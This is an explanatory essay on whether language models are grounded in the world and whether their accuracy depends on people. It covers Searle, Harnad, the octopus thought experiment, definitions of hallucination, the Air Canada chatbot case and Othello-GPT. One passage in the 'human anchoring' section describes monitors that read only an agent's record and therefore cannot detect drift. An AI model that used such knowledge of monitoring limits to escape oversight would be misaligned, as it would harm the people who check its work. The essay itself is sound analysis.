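# How AI systems are connected to the world, and whether their reliability depends on people

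## What it means for an AI system to be grounded in the world

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies train these models on enormous collections of human writing, then train them further as assistants that answer questions or agents that carry out tasks with software tools. The models write fluently about coconuts and contract law without having seen a coconut or signed a contract. They also sometimes make things up. People have long disputed whether these two facts are related.

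"Grounding" is the usual word for whatever connects a system's words or internal states to the things they are about. Some researchers think that language models have no grounding of their own, that this is why they invent facts, and that only people keep them accurate. Others think that the models are grounded, or that grounding has little bearing on accuracy. The dispute predates today's language models. Its best-known argument dates from 1980 and concerned a program that answered questions about customers in restaurants.

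### How developers train a model, and where people come in

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers gather a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and have the network guess each token from the ones before it. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the quantity that training pushes upwards:

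$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is a token in the text, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the network can use, and $\Theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, of which a large model has billions or more. The formula adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to each actual next token in the text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers a little to make the right token more probable in that context. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence that many people have written is as good a target as a true one, although developers do give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books.

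A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then, usually, on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers use this indirect method because people can often recognise a good answer but cannot easily write down a formula for one.

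People contribute to this process by writing the text, giving the feedback, and checking the model's answers once it is in use. They also decide what text to leave out. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that automatic filters against hate speech can remove legitimate writing in African American English. Unlike the text and the feedback, checking answers normally leaves the model unchanged and only stops a bad answer before anyone acts on it.

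People no longer work alone at any of the three places. Developers fill gaps in the training data with text from other models, and a stronger model often supplies the preferences in place of human annotators. Mathematics and programming have verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a software test decides whether an answer earns credit. Users check answers less reliably than one would hope. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) gave people 40 questions along with a language model's answers, and found that the participants were poor judges of which answers were reliable. In a further experiment, the answers came with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", matched to the model's internal confidence, and these phrases strongly affected how confident people were. People evidently rely on how confident an answer sounds, which helps only when that confidence matches the answer's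 accuracy.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The restaurant program came from Roger Schank's group at Yale. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader will answer that he didn't, and Schank's program could answer such questions too. Some people in the field concluded that the program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that it did not.

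Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined carrying out a computer program by hand. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English for choosing which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers will be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still won't understand a word of Chinese. Since he has everything the computer has, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand anything either, because rules for handling symbols don't supply their meaning.

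The immediate objection was that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

A different objection, which bears more directly on today's models, is that the computer could understand if it were inside a robot with a camera and arms, moving about and hammering nails. Searle first replied that this abandons the original claim, because it admits that handling symbols is not enough and that some causal link with the outside world is also needed. He then argued that the link does not help. Some of the man's symbols now come from a camera and some of those he sends out drive motors, but he does not know this and still only shuffles shapes. If understanding is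 something the man ought to notice in himself, the camera makes no difference. But if the question is only whether the symbols are connected to anything outside the room, the camera has connected some of them, whether he knows it or not. Much of the later argument about language models depends on which of these two questions people are asking.

Searle accepted that machines can think, and wrote that brains are machines that do. He denied only that running the right program could ever be sufficient for thinking, whatever the hardware.

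Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, recast the complaint as a problem that might be solved. Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every string of symbols you looked up would lead only to more symbols. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible if Chinese were your second language. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar because they already have a language and know a good deal about the world. He thought it would be impossible if Chinese were to be your *first* language, and he argued that a machine with only symbols is in that position. Its symbols can be interpreted, as the words in a book can, but the interpretation is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

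Harnad proposed connecting some words to the senses, so that words would not be defined only by other words. In his account, a system needs something like a copy of the shapes that horses cast on the eye to tell two horses apart. To call a horse a horse, it has to filter those copies down to the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever passes the filter. Once enough elementary words are grounded in this way, a dictionary can supply the rest through definitions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z".

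Harnad was writing about programs that handle arbitrary symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks among them, and he suggested that networks could do the filtering. Language models are neural networks that work with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training places the vectors for different words near each other when the words appear in similar contexts, so the vectors are not arbitrary in the way that Harnad's symbols were. This does not obviously solve the problem, however. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that a model trained on text seems to have replaced symbols that lead only to other symbols with numbers that lead only to other numbers, and that Harnad's question applies to the numbers too.

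### Five senses of "grounding"

Part of the trouble is that people use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière, both philosophers, distinguish five.

Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it stands for. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both grounded in this way, since both refer to the actual city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and movement, as when "football" is linked to the feel of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a boot on a ball. In relational grounding, a word gets its meaning from other words, as when a child learns "bachelor" through "unmarried" and "male". Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for instance when one asks the other to repeat a garbled message. Epistemic grounding connects words to a store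 of information. The standard example is MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that searched its collection of facts and rules to suggest diagnoses for blood infections. A chatbot that searches a database before it answers is a modern example.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four tie representations to further representations. A database entry must already be about dogs before it can make another representation about dogs. The same is true of a mental image of a dog, so Harnad's own solution is incomplete because it doesn't explain how the image comes to be *of* something. They allow an exception for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that referential grounding is the sense that matters here, but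 thinks the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière go on to argue that language models can achieve referential grounding, given the right causal links to the world and the right training history.

An engineer who describes a chatbot as grounded in a company's documents is using the epistemic sense of the word. A philosopher who denies that the same chatbot is grounded probably means it in the referential sense, so the two may not disagree.

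### Hallucination, confabulation and ordinary error

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a precedent on whether a landlord must repay a deposit after a flood. The model replies that the Court of Appeal settled the point in 1994, in *Harrow v. Penlee Estates*, and quotes a sentence from the judgment. No such case exists. The reply is a hallucination, a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the model's sources.

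It is also a confabulation, a narrower term for an arbitrary invention where knowledge is missing. If the lawyer asks again, the model may well give a different landlord and year, because the first ones were arbitrary. The term also covers invented accounts of how a model reached its answer, such as a claim that it found the case by searching a legal database when it had no database to search.

Suppose the model names a real case from 1996 but dates it to 1994 because a widely copied web page has the date wrong. This is an ordinary error with a cause that somebody could trace and correct, and the model would probably give the same wrong year every time.

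These categories overlap. A wrong date is fluent and false, so it also counts as a hallucination under the broad definition. Even some true statements count. If the lawyer asks for a summary of a judgment and the model adds a correct detail from elsewhere, the source does not support that detail. *TRACE* (2025), which describes a system for assessing the reliability of web pages, uses a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the model was given, and extrinsic ones, which contradict established knowledge about the world. Summarizing a judgment in the tenant's favor as a loss for the tenant is an intrinsic hallucination, while *Harrow v. Penlee Estates* is an extrinsic one. A reported hallucination rate means little unless you know which of these the researchers counted.

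### Meaning is one question and reliability another

People often confuse whether a model's words mean anything to the model with whether anyone can rely on what it says. *TRACE* adopts a definition of reliability as the degree to which one can trust content to represent the facts accurately. This definition does not require the source to understand the content.

A machine can be reliable without understanding anything. A shopkeeper can rely on an adding machine's sums all day, though Searle used the adding machine as an example of something that understands "exactly nothing". In the legal example, a simple look-up program that returns only cases from an official register would never produce *Harrow v. Penlee Estates*, but nobody would say it understands landlord and tenant law.

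Conversely, a lawyer who cites a case from memory may know what a court is and what a deposit is, and still get the case wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger point, drawn from the philosophy of mind, that a state that represents something must be capable of *mis*representing it. Cells in the visual cortex that signal edges sometimes fire when there is no edge, and this is part of what makes them signals of edges. On that view, a model whose words had real meaning would therefore be able to say false things with them.

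"Means anything to the model" covers two questions, whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world and whether the model understands anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend only the claim that the internal states can be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret them. They leave the question of understanding open. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

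All this shows that the questions are separate, but their answers could still be related. Poor grounding might cause language models to invent court cases, for example, but showing that it does would require separate evidence.

### "Human anchoring" and the four positions

Human anchoring is a label for the ways people keep a model's output tied to reality, through the text they write, the feedback they give and the checking they do. It is not an established technical term. It covers several claims, and one can accept some and reject others. For example, somebody might think that models owe all their knowledge to human writing but could work perfectly well without human checkers.

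The nearest thing to a technical use is in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), where an "anchor" is information from outside a system's own record of its work. The paper argues that a system needs one because two runs can leave identical records even though one has drifted off course and the other has not. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them, and adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. In the lawyer's draft, for example, *Harrow v. Penlee Estates* looks the same whether or not the case exists, so somebody or something has to consult the law reports. The paper also gives a rule for how often to check. If each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, and a stretch of $L$ steps between checks should come out right with probability at least $\tau$, then $L$ is the largest whole number with $p^L \ge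 \tau$. With $p = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.5$, that gives 13 steps. The paper's title assigns the anchor's role to human judgement, but this argument requires only outside information, which an automatic search of the law reports would also supply.

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean something close to the reverse. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) uses it for the tendency of an AI system's first suggestion to constrain the judgement of the person who is supposed to check it.

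There are four main positions in the debate. The first is that any contact models have with the world comes from people, and that models stay reliable only while people keep supplying text, feedback and correction. Its best-known premise comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. The second is that text carries enough information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote it, for a model trained on text to have states that are really about things. The third is that proofs, software tests, tools, experiments and perception can replace people as the check on a model's output. The fourth is that, whether or not models are grounded, they invent facts because of the statistics of prediction and scoring rules that reward a lucky guess more than "I don't know".

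## The view that language models borrow their contact with the world from people

A language model's training text includes a lot about bears, but the model has had no direct contact with them. What it writes about bears is still often true. People who think that models depend on people say this is because those who wrote the text had met bears, or had heard about them from someone who had. On this view, the model borrows its contact with bears from the writers.

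### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper contains the best-known story in this debate. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O cannot see the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is very good at statistics. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. O then cuts the cable and begins answering A itself.

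O can handle small talk. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks what B thinks, O can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B has said similar things before. O couldn't build the catapult, since it has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. O has never seen a message like this on the cable. To answer, it would have to reason about sticks and bears, but it has only the words. Bender and Koller remark that A, if she survived, would now realize that O was not B.

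The story depends on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs that match expressions ($E$) with the communicative intents ($I$) that people use them to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as getting hold of a weapon. O has seen many expressions but no intents, and Bender and Koller argue that nobody could work out the pairs from the expressions alone. The catapult conversation seems meaningful to A only because A reads a meaning into O's replies.

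The story also implies that a system with only words will fail when somebody needs something new. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its replies would not have helped. Today's models, however, give sensible advice about bears and sticks. One can answer that O had only the chatter of two castaways to learn from, whereas the models were trained on wilderness manuals written by knowledgeable people. That seems fair, but it replaces the original prediction with a different claim, that a system with only words will often succeed by drawing on other people's experience.

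### Harnad on being told about mushrooms

In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) makes the revised claim. He returns, through a long conversation with GPT-4, to his old problem of a dictionary that defines words only with other words.

Suppose you are shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. You can learn which ones to eat by trial and error, or somebody who already knows can tell you that the safe ones have, say, brown caps and no ring on the stem. Harnad calls these direct and indirect grounding. Being told is safer, but it works only if you already know what "brown", "cap" and "ring" refer to. You may have learned those words from descriptions too, but the chain of descriptions has to end in things you have seen and handled.

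Harnad and his co-workers found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in an ordinary dictionary, so a learner who had grounded those words could get the rest from definitions. He doesn't think that children learn a language by grounding exactly those words. In his view, though, definitions can't ground anything for a model trained only on text, because it has grounded none of the words to begin with. Harnad tells GPT-4 that it has neither direct nor indirect grounding, rejecting its suggestion that it has at least the indirect kind.

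GPT-4 could still teach the castaway about mushrooms, as a printed field guide could, because the castaway knows what the words refer to and the people who wrote the guide knew the mushrooms. Harnad calls a dictionary's words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who compiled it, and a model's words parasitic on that of the people who wrote its training text.

Harnad says he is surprised by how well this works, and offers some hunches about why. Over trillions of words, what people say and leave unsaid may form patterns that resemble the world they are talking about. Neural networks also internally sort things into sharply separated categories, somewhat as human perception does. Harnad calls such influences "benign biases", which would steer a model towards sensible sentences without connecting it to the world.

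If he is right, a completely ungrounded system could be accurate most of the time, and its lack of grounding alone would give little reason to expect it to invent court cases. In any case, Harnad doesn't seem to be trying to explain errors. In another exchange, *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, Harnad insists that understanding and meaning are matters for the study of cognition and have nothing to do with how well a tool functions.

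### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, connect grounding with error. They compare how a person and a model get from a question to a claim about the world. For this they use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes a subject through the arrows between its parts. Their arrows are relations, so one starting point can lead to several results, as when a sentence has two readings.

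The person's route has two steps:

$$H \xrightarrow{\text{consult}} C \xrightarrow{\text{interpret}} \mathrm{Pred}(W)$$

$H$ contains the situations of people who want to know something, such as Alice, who wants to know what plants need for photosynthesis. $C$ is the content that people have written, and Alice looks up the relevant part of it. $W$ is the set of possible worlds, or ways things could be. $\mathrm{Pred}(W)$ is the set of propositions about them, where a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. Alice reads a textbook and gets some propositions about plants from it.

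The model's route is longer:

$$H \xrightarrow{\text{prompt}} C' \rightarrow G \times C' \xrightarrow{\text{run}} O \xrightarrow{\text{interpret}} \mathrm{Pred}(W)$$

Alice types her question, which becomes a string of tokens in $C'$. The next arrow pairs the string with one trained model from $G$, the space of all models that training could produce. Running the model gives an output in $O$, another string of tokens, which Alice interprets. Floridi and colleagues stress that Alice does the interpreting. The output "Paris" becomes a claim about France only when somebody reads it as one.

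The trained model's own history is $C \rightarrow C' \rightarrow D(C') \rightarrow G$. Developers turn human writing ($C$) into tokens ($C'$), build a dataset ($D(C')$) from the tokens and train the model ($G$) on it. The model's route therefore starts with a person asking a question, passes through something made from human writing and ends with a person reading the output.

The diagram has one more arrow, $x: H \rightarrow W$, which stands for experience. People can look at snow as well as read about it, but the model's route has no such arrow, so a model can only go from quoted sentences to more quoted sentences. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model learns that people *say* Paris is the capital of France, not that it *is*. People can also be asked to justify what they say and held responsible for it, which Floridi and colleagues regard as part of meaning something. They call the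 model's situation "epistemic parasitism", borrowing Harnad's word, and intend the term neutrally.

They apply this strictly, counting photographs, search results and a robot's sensor readings as further content. They say the same about an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models appear to link words to scenes. Harnad, by contrast, thinks a robot's words would be grounded if it could do everything we can do in the world, as well as talk about it, although he leaves open whether it would feel anything.

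### Hallucination as going beyond the human answer

Floridi and colleagues use the two routes to define hallucination. For a situation $h$, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the propositions that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable content, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ the propositions that a reader would take from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

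and it hallucinates if its answer contains anything that the human set does not. If Alice's textbook gives light, carbon dioxide and water, a model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. A model that answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil" has hallucinated. A refusal gives the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so a model that declines to answer is always sound.

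Vague questions need a stricter rule. Suppose tenants in two countries with different laws type the same question about getting a deposit back. The model receives only the words, so the safe answer contains only what is true for both. In symbols, it is the intersection of $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ over every situation $h$ that could have produced the prompt.

Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that the missing experience arrow plays no part in this. They list six places where the two routes can diverge: turning text into tokens, building the dataset, training, writing the prompt, the randomness in running the model, and reading the output. The list doesn't include lack of experience. By their definition, a model that refused every question would never hallucinate, even though it would have no experience of the world.

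They nevertheless conclude that hallucinations are built into language models and that no technique can eradicate them. This conclusion also requires that a system with no access to the world cannot tell a plausible sentence from a true one. That may be right, but the diagram doesn't prove it.

### What Air Canada's chatbot got wrong

Floridi and colleagues test the definition on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on the airline's bereavement travel page, customers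 could not apply after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused the request.

The correct proposition is therefore that customers must apply before they travel, and the chatbot's was that they could apply afterwards:

$$P_{\text{human}}(h) = \{\text{apply before travel}\}, \qquad P_{\text{AI}}(h) = \{\text{may apply after travel}\}$$

The chatbot's set is not contained in the human set, so the answer counts as a hallucination. (Floridi and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels, giving "refund after flight" as the real policy, but this doesn't affect the logic.) They also consider a chatbot that gives both the right policy and the wrong one. It fails too, because one proposition outside the human set is enough. The actual case was close to this, since the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could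 have found the rule there. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

This is an awkward example for a theory of language models, because the chatbot probably wasn't one. The tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the company had developed it before generative AI was available, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, suggests that it may have matched keywords to scripted replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, an employee with ordinary experience of the world wrote the mistake. The definition still classes the answer as a hallucination, as it would a misprint in a leaflet. It identifies bad answers well enough, but this case is no evidence that a lack of grounding causes them.

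The example is also unusually favorable to the definition, because an official document can't settle most facts. It can settle what an airline's refund policy is, since the policy is whatever the airline has decided.

### A true discovery that nobody has made

Defining hallucination as going beyond what people could draw from reliable content creates a problem when a model discovers something new. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers had used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model did most of the research itself, while people supplied direction, computing power and extensive verification. No document had described the attack before then, so the definition, taken literally, makes the model's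 first correct description of it a hallucination.

A discovery that contradicted the human record would be even harder for this view to accommodate. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that, according to the cryptographer Valsorda, now help to secure much of the web. The curves were derived from unexplained starting numbers, or seeds, which apparently came from the National Security Agency. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) gives the usual story, that the agency's Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a string of text and then forgot the string. If that story is wrong and a model works out where the seeds really came from, the definition would class the model as hallucinating, even though it would class a model that repeats the false story as sound.

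Floridi and colleagues accept half of this. They say that a statement can be false without being a hallucination, if the human benchmark already contained the mistake, and that a true statement can fail the test. Their example is a customer service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that correctly answered a question about Python programming, which its support documents did not cover. That verdict is reasonable for a support chatbot but would be odd for the HAWK attack.

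Defenders of this view can reply in two ways. One is to appeal to the idealised person. The HAWK attack follows from the scheme's published design, so a perfect mathematician with unlimited time could have derived it from existing content, and might work out the origin of the seeds by trying every likely method. This reply lets the view account for true discoveries. But nobody can consult a reader who sees every consequence of everything published. And if that reader can reason carefully from human texts to facts no person has noticed, it is unclear why a model couldn't do the same.

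The other reply, which seems better, uses their distinction between unwarranted and untrue statements. In a footnote they equate hallucination with output that the evidence available to the system does not warrant, and add that such output may be true. A lucky guess about the seeds would then be a hallucination, which sounds right, while a worked-out answer that others can reproduce would not be. But this definition no longer requires a human benchmark, because evidence can come from running a program as well as from reading what somebody wrote.

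### From borrowed contact to dependence on people

Floridi and colleagues' practical advice is modest. They would trust models in areas where the models have proved sound, and add constraints or verification elsewhere. The stronger claim, that models stay reliable only while people keep supplying text, feedback and correction, needs an argument of its own. One can assemble it from the materials above:

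1. A language model's only link to the facts is text that people wrote and judgements that people made.
2. The model cannot itself compare a sentence with the world.
3. So where human coverage is thin, or people withdraw it, the model's errors go uncorrected.

The claim that people are a model's only link to the world can be tested by looking at what developers feed into the model. It is nearly true of a model that has only been pretrained on text. It is less obviously true of one trained with verifiable rewards, although people wrote the software that checks its answers.

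Floridi and colleagues make a philosophical claim when they say that a model cannot compare a sentence with the world. Suppose a model writes that a server room is at 30 degrees, reads a sensor, and changes the figure to 19. On their account, the model has compared the sentence with more content, and no sensor would change that. The corrected sentence is still accurate. Nobody wrote "19", which is hard to reconcile with their definition of content as human-authored.

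A defender can point out that people installed the sensor, calibrated it and will notice when it breaks. This is probably the best version of the view, and it is true of many systems, but it makes the dependence on people much weaker. Human work done once, years ago, may keep a sensor accurate for a long time, while the numbered argument requires that people keep contributing.

The conclusion can also be tested. It predicts more errors on subjects that people have written little about, but so does the rival view that invented facts come from the statistics of prediction, since a model has fewer examples of rare facts to learn from. Finding such errors would therefore not favour either view. A better test is to remove people from the process, for example by training models on other models' output, which can lead to model collapse, or by replacing human judges with an automatic check. If models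 stay accurate when no person carries out the check, the argument fails for that kind of task, regardless of whether the model's words mean anything.

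## The view that text alone can connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the internal states of a language model trained on text can be about the world in their own right. They accept that such a model has access to the world only through people, which is the central point for Harnad and for Floridi and colleagues. But they think the model can be in much the same position as most people who talk about uranium, who have never been near any. These people learned the word from teachers and newspapers, and what they say with it is still about uranium.

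### What frogs have and tree rings lack

Their theory of reference comes from teleosemantics, which philosophers developed mainly with animals in mind. Cojocariu, who thinks it fails for language models, explains how it works for frogs. When a fly crosses a frog's view, certain cells in the frog's eye fire and the tongue strikes. Frogs whose cells fired at flies rather than shadows ate enough to survive and have offspring. Frogs have these cells today because the firing carried information about flies, so the cells' function is to detect flies, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. If the cells fire at a BB pellet, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Tree rings also carry information, about the tree's age, but no tree survived because of that information. Nobody thinks that tree rings represent anything, and they can't misrepresent the tree's age.

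Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from cases like these. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, however long the causal chain (the information condition), and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped (the selection condition). Neither condition requires understanding or consciousness.

This means the theory also covers simple devices. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, pointed out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until their internal states guide them well, and asked what the difference was. A defender could accept that a heating controller represents the temperature, but then the claim that a language model's states refer to things is less remarkable than it sounds.

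### Quarks, ancient cities and colors for the blind

To meet the information condition, text has to carry traces of the world it describes. Some of these traces are in the form of the language itself. Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for similar colors probably appear together more often than words for dissimilar ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments from 2022 in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few color names with their numerical codes and asked for the codes of other colors. GPT-3 did well, but it may have learned the codes from the many web pages that list them. Memorization is less likely to explain another of their tests, in which GPT-3 learned directions such as "left" and "north" from a few examples in small grids made of text characters, and could still apply them when the researchers rotated the grids.

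A language model is connected to the world through people, but people are connected to many things in the same way. Nobody alive has visited ancient Babylon, and nobody has ever seen a quark, yet we know about both from books, diagrams, instruments and other people. Knowing about something therefore doesn't require direct contact with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language model as one more link in a chain of testimony.

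An anonymous correspondent similarly told Harnad that blind people know a great deal about color from sighted people's descriptions. Harnad (2023) replied in *Vector Grounding?* that blind people can use these descriptions only because they have enough direct experience to ground the words.

Harnad has identified a real difference. The quark example shows that someone can know about a thing without having encountered it, but everyone who has learned about quarks has encountered plenty of other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models' complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it decides whether the models' states refer. Harnad asks what words mean *to* the speaker, so each speaker needs some direct contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what the words are about, and for that the chain only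 has to reach uranium at some point.

### How training could select for facts

The selection condition looks harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, true or not.

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. If a model is asked to name the capital of Australia, human raters who care about accuracy will prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", and their preference depends on a fact about Australia. Internal states that help the model answer correctly survive this training because of the information they carry. They therefore acquire the function of carrying that information, at least on subjects where the raters cared about accuracy.

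Raters can reward only what they *believe* to be accurate. Cojocariu stresses that a rater compares a piece of text with her own beliefs and gives the model only a numerical reward. If the raters thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, the same procedure would favor "Sydney". One could therefore say that training selects states for tracking the raters' opinions rather than for tracking Australia, a difference that matters whenever the raters are wrong.

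Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-word training may be enough in some domains. The argument starts from a link between prediction and compression. If a model gave the actual next token probability $P$, a compression program using the model can store that token in about

$$-\log_2 P \text{ bits.}$$

Training a network to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text, because the higher the probability the model gives a token, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. A token given a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token given a probability of 1/1024 takes ten. People can describe the same situation in very many ways, so memorizing the descriptions one by one is inefficient. A network that keeps track of the situation itself can encode many descriptions in far fewer bits. Training should therefore favor such a network, and it would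 favor its internal states because they carry information about what the text describes.

This view is most convincing where a simple structure generates the text, as in a board game. It is weaker for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday, which a network can't work out from anything simpler and has to memorize.

### Why cameras and bodies are not the answer

In an early version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that millions of people have brain implants that record everything they see, hear and do from birth. Engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's data would be far richer than text, but it would still consist of records of other people's contact with the world, so the network would differ from a language model only in degree.

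The same version discusses CLIP, a system that learned to match images with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière saw no obvious way for this training to give CLIP's states the function of representing the world, so they concluded that a text-only chatbot fine-tuned for accuracy is a better candidate for reference than a system trained on photographs. This seems to conflict with their argument about compression. If predicting descriptions of dogs favors states that track dogs, matching captions to pictures of dogs presumably does too.

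Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger case that giving a language model a body does not by itself connect it to the world. In the robot system SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into a list of steps, and separate software carries them out. Nobody retrained the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so they had no effect on the model's states, and the body adds nothing to the model's own reference. By the same reasoning, a robot model that learns from its successes and failures can gain something from having a body. On their view, reference depends on training history, so cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

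### Meaning from other words and from other speakers

Some other arguments that text is enough do not rely on reference. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a system's internal states relate to one another. On this view, having the concept of an aunt means having a state that relates in the right way to the states for "sister", "parent" and "niece". A model trained only on text could have such states.

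Floridi and colleagues accept that models contain systematic relations of this kind but deny that these amount to human meaning, because human concepts are also tied to perception, action and giving reasons. Even if conceptual role explains what a model's words mean, it wouldn't show which of them stand for anything in the world. A network trained only on Tolkien would have a rich and consistent set of relations among hobbits, elves and rings, even though hobbits and elves don't exist.

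In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen draw on a philosophical tradition which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Its best-known example is from Hilary Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community that used the word for those trees and in which some people could identify them. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings in a model's training data have similar histories of use, and that these may be enough to connect the model's words with the world.

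This view easily explains how a model can be wrong about elms and still be talking about them. It doesn't need any particular state inside the model to track elms. But it does require the model to continue the community's use of words, and Floridi and colleagues would dispute that a model does this. They distinguish participants in a linguistic practice from tools that participants use. A participant can make a commitment and have to defend it. If reference requires this ability, a chatbot's "elm" gets its reference from the person reading it. Putnam's example doesn't settle whether reference requires it, because Putnam was himself a participant.

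### The board inside a game-playing model

Experiments can at least show whether training on text produces internal states that track what the text describes. The best-known ones concern Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. In a 2023 study, Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of games. The transcripts listed the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board, but the researchers could read the current position from the network's internal numbers.

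That alone doesn't show that the network *uses* the position, since information can be present in a system without affecting anything, as it is in tree rings. The interventions are stronger evidence. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in the network's internal space that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. When they altered the numbers to flip a disc on this internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The states seem to exist because tracking the board helps with prediction, as the selection condition requires.

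Othello is an easy case, however, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no amount of writing about bears determines where they are. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues tested a messier case by training networks on turn-by-turn directions for trips through New York, generated from a street map and the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their results show that good predictions don't prove a network has learned an accurate map. The networks nearly always produced valid routes, but the map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' predictions included streets that don't exist, and the networks did badly when they had to take detours.

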